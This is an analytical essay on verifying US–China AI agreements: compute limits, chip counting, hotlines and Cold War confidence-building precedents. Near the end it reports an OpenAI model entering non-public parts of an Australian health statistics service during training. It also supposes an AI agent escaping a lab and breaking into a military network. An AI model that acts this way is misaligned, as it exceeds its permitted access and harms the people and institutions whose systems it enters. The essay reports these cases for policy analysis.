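| Chip time inspectors must verify in a 100,000-chip data centre | 68% | 97% |
| Random checks needed there for a 95% chance of picking a false record | 8 | 92 |
| Time 3,000 exempt military chips would need to reach the limit | 2.6 years | 3 months |

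Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden data centres would be the first part of verification to fail as limits fall. Monitoring known chips would cost more but remain possible. By the same arithmetic, the limit could fall only about threefold, to 3 × 10²⁵, before a data centre that satellites might miss could exceed it in 90 days. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the negotiators would have about a year before they needed a limit that low.

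Governments could instead set limits on what models can do. McCandlish wants rules to consider a model's capabilities and the speed of AI research as well as the size of training runs. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, has proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes shared measures but points out that pretraining loss ignores the second stage, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code.

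Anthropic has also begun to publish other measures of its progress. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. These measures could reveal rapid progress that would not show up in a count of operations.

Capability tests work best when the developer cooperates, because a state could train a model to do badly on them. The tests could help inspectors decide which declared models need closer scrutiny, but they would not help find a secret training run, since inspectors cannot test a model they do not know about.

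Monitoring how states use finished models may remain practical for longer than monitoring how they train them. A government might secretly train a strong model on a few thousand chips, but running a very large number of copies at once would take many more. Scher and Thiergart consider such monitoring critical for many goals, but difficult because inspectors would have to know about every copy. They suggest using strong security to keep a model inside one data centre and monitoring that data centre closely.

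This would also be a much bigger job than monitoring a few leading companies. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing power probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Inspectors would have to check many chips used for cloud services, video recommendations and other ordinary work. All three replies still depend on a good count of the chips, so counting them would be worthwhile even if the limit on training runs soon became obsolete.

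### Would a deal bind Washington more than Beijing?

Like the NIPP, many American sceptics expect the United States to keep its word while China cheats. In a 2025 interview quoted by Cankaya and colleagues, Vice President JD Vance said he did not know whether the United States should pause dangerous AI development. If China carried on, he said, Americans might find themselves "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

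The United States would rely on its own inspectors and could leave the agreement if China blocked them. These safeguards work well for chips the inspectors have counted, but less well for chips China might have hidden beforehand. A limit of 10²⁵ would make the problem of hidden chips worse, since 3,200 chips are only about 0.3% of the Chinese total in Epoch AI's figures.

The sceptics are also right that whistleblowers would probably expose American violations more readily than Chinese ones. American engineers can talk to journalists, sue their employers and testify to Congress, while a Chinese engineer who reported a secret project would take a much greater risk. Monitoring based on chip counts, sensors and sealed records would be less one-sided.

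China could also reasonably fear that the United States would cheat. If the United States had ten times as many AI chips as China, a secret 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations would take up only about 0.3% of American chip time, compared with 3% of China's. To rule out such a run, Chinese inspectors would have to verify about 99.7% of American chip time.

The sceptics' objection is stronger if the agreement caps the size of training runs instead of just requiring states to declare them. The United States has more chips, so it would give up more even if both sides complied. It could keep any lead it had in algorithms, because a more efficient developer can train a better model within the same limit. But algorithms are easier to steal than thousands of chips, so American officials might not want to depend on that lead.

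The United States could reduce its risk by insisting on a joint count of chips before accepting any cap on training runs. If China refused access, or if inspectors found many undeclared chips, the United States would have revealed some information about its own data centres but would not yet have limited its training runs.

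## Can data exchange and hotlines replace inspection?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed only to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. They have not agreed to count each other's AI chips. The talks and the channel are confidence-building measures, which *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) describes as voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate.

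Data exchange and hotlines are meant to stop a government from mistaking an exercise or an accident for an attack. They do not limit anyone's weapons. If a state announces its large exercises weeks ahead, its neighbours can worry less about those and pay more attention to an unannounced one. A working hotline lets a worried government ask its rival what is going on. But a state preparing an attack can send a false notice or ignore the call, so the best test of these measures is how they performed in past crises.

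### Rules for warships

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often followed each other closely and sometimes collided. The American destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days in May 1967. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier.

In May 1972, the two navies signed an agreement on incidents at sea. Their captains promised to keep clear of each other's formations, to use agreed signals, and not to aim guns or missile launchers at passing ships. Naval officers from both countries met every year to review complaints. The agreement did not limit the number of ships or set a minimum distance between them.

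The rules faced their first serious test in October 1973, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. About 150 American and Soviet ships crowded into the Mediterranean while their governments backed opposite sides, and American forces worldwide went on higher alert. The two navies largely kept to the rules and avoided collisions.

The agreement needed no inspectors, because a captain could see for himself whether the other ship was turning away. Both navies also had a strong reason to comply, since neither wanted to lose a ship by accident. The agreement worked less well when a collision was intentional. In 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships off Crimea, in waters that Moscow claimed. The agreement covered only the high seas, and the governments disagreed about whether the Americans had a right to be there.

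### Forty-two days' notice

In Stockholm in 1986, European states, the United States and Canada agreed on similar rules for armies. They promised to give 42 days' notice of any exercise involving at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and to invite foreign observers to any involving at least 17,000 troops. Each state could also demand an inspection, which the host could not refuse. American officers used this right in August 1987 to inspect a Soviet exercise near Minsk, and found that it matched what Moscow had announced.

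The Vienna Document of 1990 added a yearly exchange of data on forces and a procedure that lets a worried state ask another to explain "unusual" military activity. The other state is supposed to reply within 48 hours. Later versions lowered the thresholds for military activities to 9,000 troops for giving notice and 13,000 for inviting observers.

Russia learned to work around the rules on announcing and observing military exercises. A state need not give advance notice of an exercise if its own troops are not warned either. Russia held such an exercise with about 150,000 troops in February 2014, as it was seizing Crimea. In 2017 Russia and Belarus announced a joint exercise of 12,700 troops, just below the number that would have required them to invite observers. Many Western governments thought the true number was several times higher.

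On 11 February 2022 Ukraine asked Russia to explain the large force near its borders. Russia did not answer within 48 hours and did not attend the meeting that Ukraine then requested. Russia invaded on 24 February.

Russia's silence was suspicious, but it was weaker evidence of a coming attack than it may seem in hindsight. Moscow had also skipped a meeting about its troops in April 2021, and it did not invade then. When a state routinely ignores questions, others struggle to tell when its silence means something. Western governments learned of the coming attack mostly from satellites and their intelligence agencies. The procedure also gave Ukraine no way to stop the attack.

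### Forms that nobody checks

BWC members have exchanged data every year since 1987. Each April they are supposed to report:

- their high-containment laboratories and biological defence programmes
- unusual outbreaks of disease
- how they publish research
- relevant laws
- any offensive or defensive programmes since 1946
- factories that make vaccines for people

Around 70 states filed returns in 2011, and 113 did in 2025. That is still only about 60% of the members, and the public can read just 39 of the 2025 returns.

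No international body checks whether the returns are true. The treaty's small staff in Geneva collects and distributes them but has no mandate to assess them, so the checking falls to other governments and a few private researchers. Many governments lack the people to do it, and a return may be in a language they cannot easily read.

The Soviet Union filed returns while it ran a huge biological weapons programme, and the other members had no procedure for detecting that the returns were false. The United States omitted its secret biodefence projects of the late 1990s from its returns.

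The returns are more useful when somebody can check them on site, as visitors to the Lugar Center did with Georgia's in 2018.

### Phones that ring in empty rooms

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and used it heavily during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, President Johnson told the Soviet leadership that American carrier aircraft were on their way to investigate. The Soviet navy was watching the carriers, so it could check whether the aircraft did what he had said.

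Hotlines between Washington and Beijing have a much worse record. The two governments have had a leaders' hotline since 1998 and a defence ministry line since 2008, but Chinese leaders have often not answered when relations were at their worst.

| Crisis | What happened to the contacts |
|---|---|
| American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade, May 1999 | President Jiang Zemin did not take President Clinton's call for about a week |
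| Collision of an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter, April 2001 | Chinese officials did not return the American ambassador's calls for many hours |
| Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, August 2022 | China cancelled talks between military commanders and regular meetings on safety at sea |
| American shooting down of a Chinese balloon, February 2023 | China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart |

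Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy in the Biden White House, complained in 2021 that the hotline to Beijing had rung for hours in an empty room. China leaves calls unanswered partly as a matter of policy. Its officials have long argued that reliable crisis lines would make American forces feel safer about operating close to China's coast, so if Beijing wants those forces to worry about an accident, it has a reason not to answer.

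Hotlines sometimes work. In October 2020 General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, learned from intelligence that Chinese commanders feared an American attack. He called his counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, and told him that none was coming. Li took the call, perhaps because he wanted reassurance and could accept it without political damage. A hotline depends on both governments wanting to talk at the same time, which better equipment cannot guarantee.

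### Voluntary promises on military AI

In February 2023 the United States proposed a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. States that endorse it promise to review weapons against the laws of war, test systems throughout their use, train the people who operate them, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but China and Russia had not. The first version called for human control over nuclear weapons decisions, but the final text of November 2023 left that out. Endorsing states do not have to report what they have done, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the declaration has changed anything.

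A parallel series of summits on responsible military AI began in The Hague in the same month. The United States and China both backed the first summit's call to action, but China did not join the United States in backing the document from the second, held in Seoul in 2024. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that the organisers postponed the third summit from September 2025 to February 2026.

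The third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, produced a non-binding commitment to human oversight, risk assessments, testing and more openness about how armed forces make decisions with AI. The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026) reports that fewer than half of the countries there signed it, and that both the United States and China declined. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each government fears that restraint would help a less careful enemy.

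That fear is reasonable for a ban on autonomous weapons, but less so for this text. An army has its own reasons to test a system before relying on it, and nobody could have forced a signatory to go further. If the two leading AI powers would not sign even a voluntary commitment, they seem unlikely to negotiate inspections through the same summits.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in September

The United States and China have been more willing to deal with each other directly. They held a government dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. The Trump administration held its first round in September 2026 as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

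Xi then visited Washington, and the two governments published nearly matching statements, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. Both said they would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and create a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese government promised it "in November".

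Separately, China and the United States agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces and communicating during them. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) notes that China's one-page statement gave few details. The step is modest, but it matters because the trade officials who started the AI talks do not command forces. If an AI system broke into a military network, the generals would probably have to decide how to respond before the treasury secretary could explain the incident.

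It is doubtful whether the November exchange took place as a separate meeting. In September, Bessent said senior officials would discuss AI risks in Shenzhen in November, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that as of 17 November, the day before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, the governments had not announced a date for the exchange.

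Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but Xinhua mentioned no dialogue session and no progress on the incident channel in its account of the meeting. Five days later, Abiri (2026) still described the next round only as scheduled for November in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a commentary for the Chinese business publication Caixin. Officials may have met in private, or the governments may count the leaders' own conversation as the exchange, but the only result anyone has made public is the understanding on human involvement that Bessent described.

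The leaders also agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, which could include AI. They are next due to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to AsiaOne.

### Alarms without a threshold

Lonergan concludes that the September arrangements are not arms control. They would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power between them, and they have no provisions for verification or enforcement. She thinks it is more useful to judge them by whether they lower the risk of accidental escalation. Despite their rivalry, both governments have reason to want that risk lowered, because both are bringing AI into nuclear-armed forces. Lonergan expects the Cold War record to offer some guidance, but warns that AI and today's politics raise new difficulties.

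One difficulty is deciding what to report. EconoTimes notes that the governments have not said who would staff the channel, what should happen after an alert or which incidents would count. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal training exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Washington might reasonably not have reported this to Beijing, since neither China nor any military was involved, but Beijing would certainly have wanted to know if the same model had entered a Chinese hospital network.

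Chinese and American commentators broadly agree on what is missing. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, proposes that the two sides first define a "major risk" and a serious loss of control. They would then agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if one side fails to report. A penalty for failing to report would make the channel more than a voluntary measure, but neither side could impose it without first learning of an incident that the other had hidden.

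American and Chinese security experts have proposed stricter rules for the most dangerous cases. They warn that an AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave a government only minutes to decide whether its rival had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* reports that their proposals include putting nuclear systems off limits, keeping humans in control of major cyberattacks, and creating a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI. The hotline would be the easiest to set up. The other two would be promises about secret systems, with the same problems as any promise of human control.

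Bessent also expects the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), although EconoTimes reports that China's public summary did not list this. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. A standard test of whether a model obeys a shutdown command might qualify. A test of how well a model can break into power grids would be harder to share, because an attacker could learn from the questions.

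### Would Beijing believe a warning?

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a Chinese military network, and Chinese officials initially see a 30% chance that Washington ordered it. The Americans then call to say that the agent escaped from a company's laboratory. The call is useful only if an innocent government would be more likely to make it than a guilty one. By Bayes' theorem, with p for the initial suspicion:

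**suspicion afterwards = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)**

Here a is the chance that a government behind the attack would make such a call, and b is the chance that an innocent one would. If both are 90%, suspicion stays at 30%. If a is only 30% and b is still 90%, suspicion falls to about 13%.

The Americans could do better by giving China information it could check immediately, such as the addresses the agent was using and the minute when the company would shut it down. An attacker would be reluctant to end its own operation. If that lowered *a* to 5%, suspicion would fall to about 2%. The message about the USS Liberty worked similarly, because Soviet ships could watch where the aircraft went. A good incident channel therefore needs a little verification, even though no treaty requires it.

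The channel could also make a crisis worse. With the same figures of 30% and 90%, hearing nothing would raise China's suspicion from 30% to 75%. That would be dangerous if the American government had not found out yet, which is quite possible when a private company runs the model. Negotiators could reduce this danger by agreeing that silence in the first hours means little, and by requiring companies to alert their own government quickly.

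Chinese officials would also remember what else Washington says about China. In the same interview in which he described the Shenzhen understanding, Bessent called Chinese models used in cyberattacks "dangerous" and said that America's technological lead was the best defence.

### A first step or a substitute?

The most encouraging precedent is from the last years of the Cold War. The inspections agreed at Stockholm in 1986 gave Soviet officers about a year to get used to foreign inspectors before they had to accept far more intrusive inspections under the INF Treaty. In September 1987 the two governments also agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, at first mainly to send notices of missile launches. The same centres later carried the notifications for the INF Treaty, START I and New START, over a channel that trained staff were already using every day.

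An AI channel could develop similarly. If the two sides sent each other routine notices, perhaps about tests or minor accidents, officials would know whom to call and what a normal message looked like. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, call this "a habit of talking". Agreed test methods would help too, because inspectors could not enforce a limit on model capabilities until both sides measured those capabilities the same way.

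Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that treaties like those of the Cold War are unlikely to work among three major nuclear powers with unresolved disputes, but that concern about AI has already produced modest cooperation on nuclear risks. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee thinks China has its own incentive to support rules on misuse and crisis communication. Lee argues that after Anthropic gave only selected users access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, Beijing began to worry that American companies could build cyber tools that left Chinese networks exposed.

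The other precedents are less encouraging. The BWC's members agreed on their data returns in 1986, and 40 years later the treaty still has no inspectors. The agreement on incidents at sea worked well but never led to limits on the two navies. Soviet leaders had already decided to reduce their forces when the Stockholm rules were agreed, and the rules probably helped them do it faster. There is little sign that such measures make leaders want reductions if they don't already.

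Data exchanges and hotlines can give governments an excuse to avoid stricter controls. A leader under pressure to control military AI can point to a dialogue, even if it has no agenda or date. Diplomats who spend two years negotiating the definition of an incident have less time to work on counting chips. Exchanged data can also create false confidence. A neighbour that believed Russia's figure of 12,700 troops in 2017, or trusted the Soviet biological returns of the late 1980s, would have been worse informed than one that had received nothing.

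The risk of false confidence is smallest when a measure covers something the other side can see for itself, such as ships at sea, and greatest for declarations about laboratories or software. An AI incident falls between these, because the victim can see the intrusion but not who ordered it. On this reasoning, Washington and Beijing could safely rely on an incident channel to explain accidents that both already know about, but they would still need inspectors or very good intelligence to discover anything either wanted to hide.
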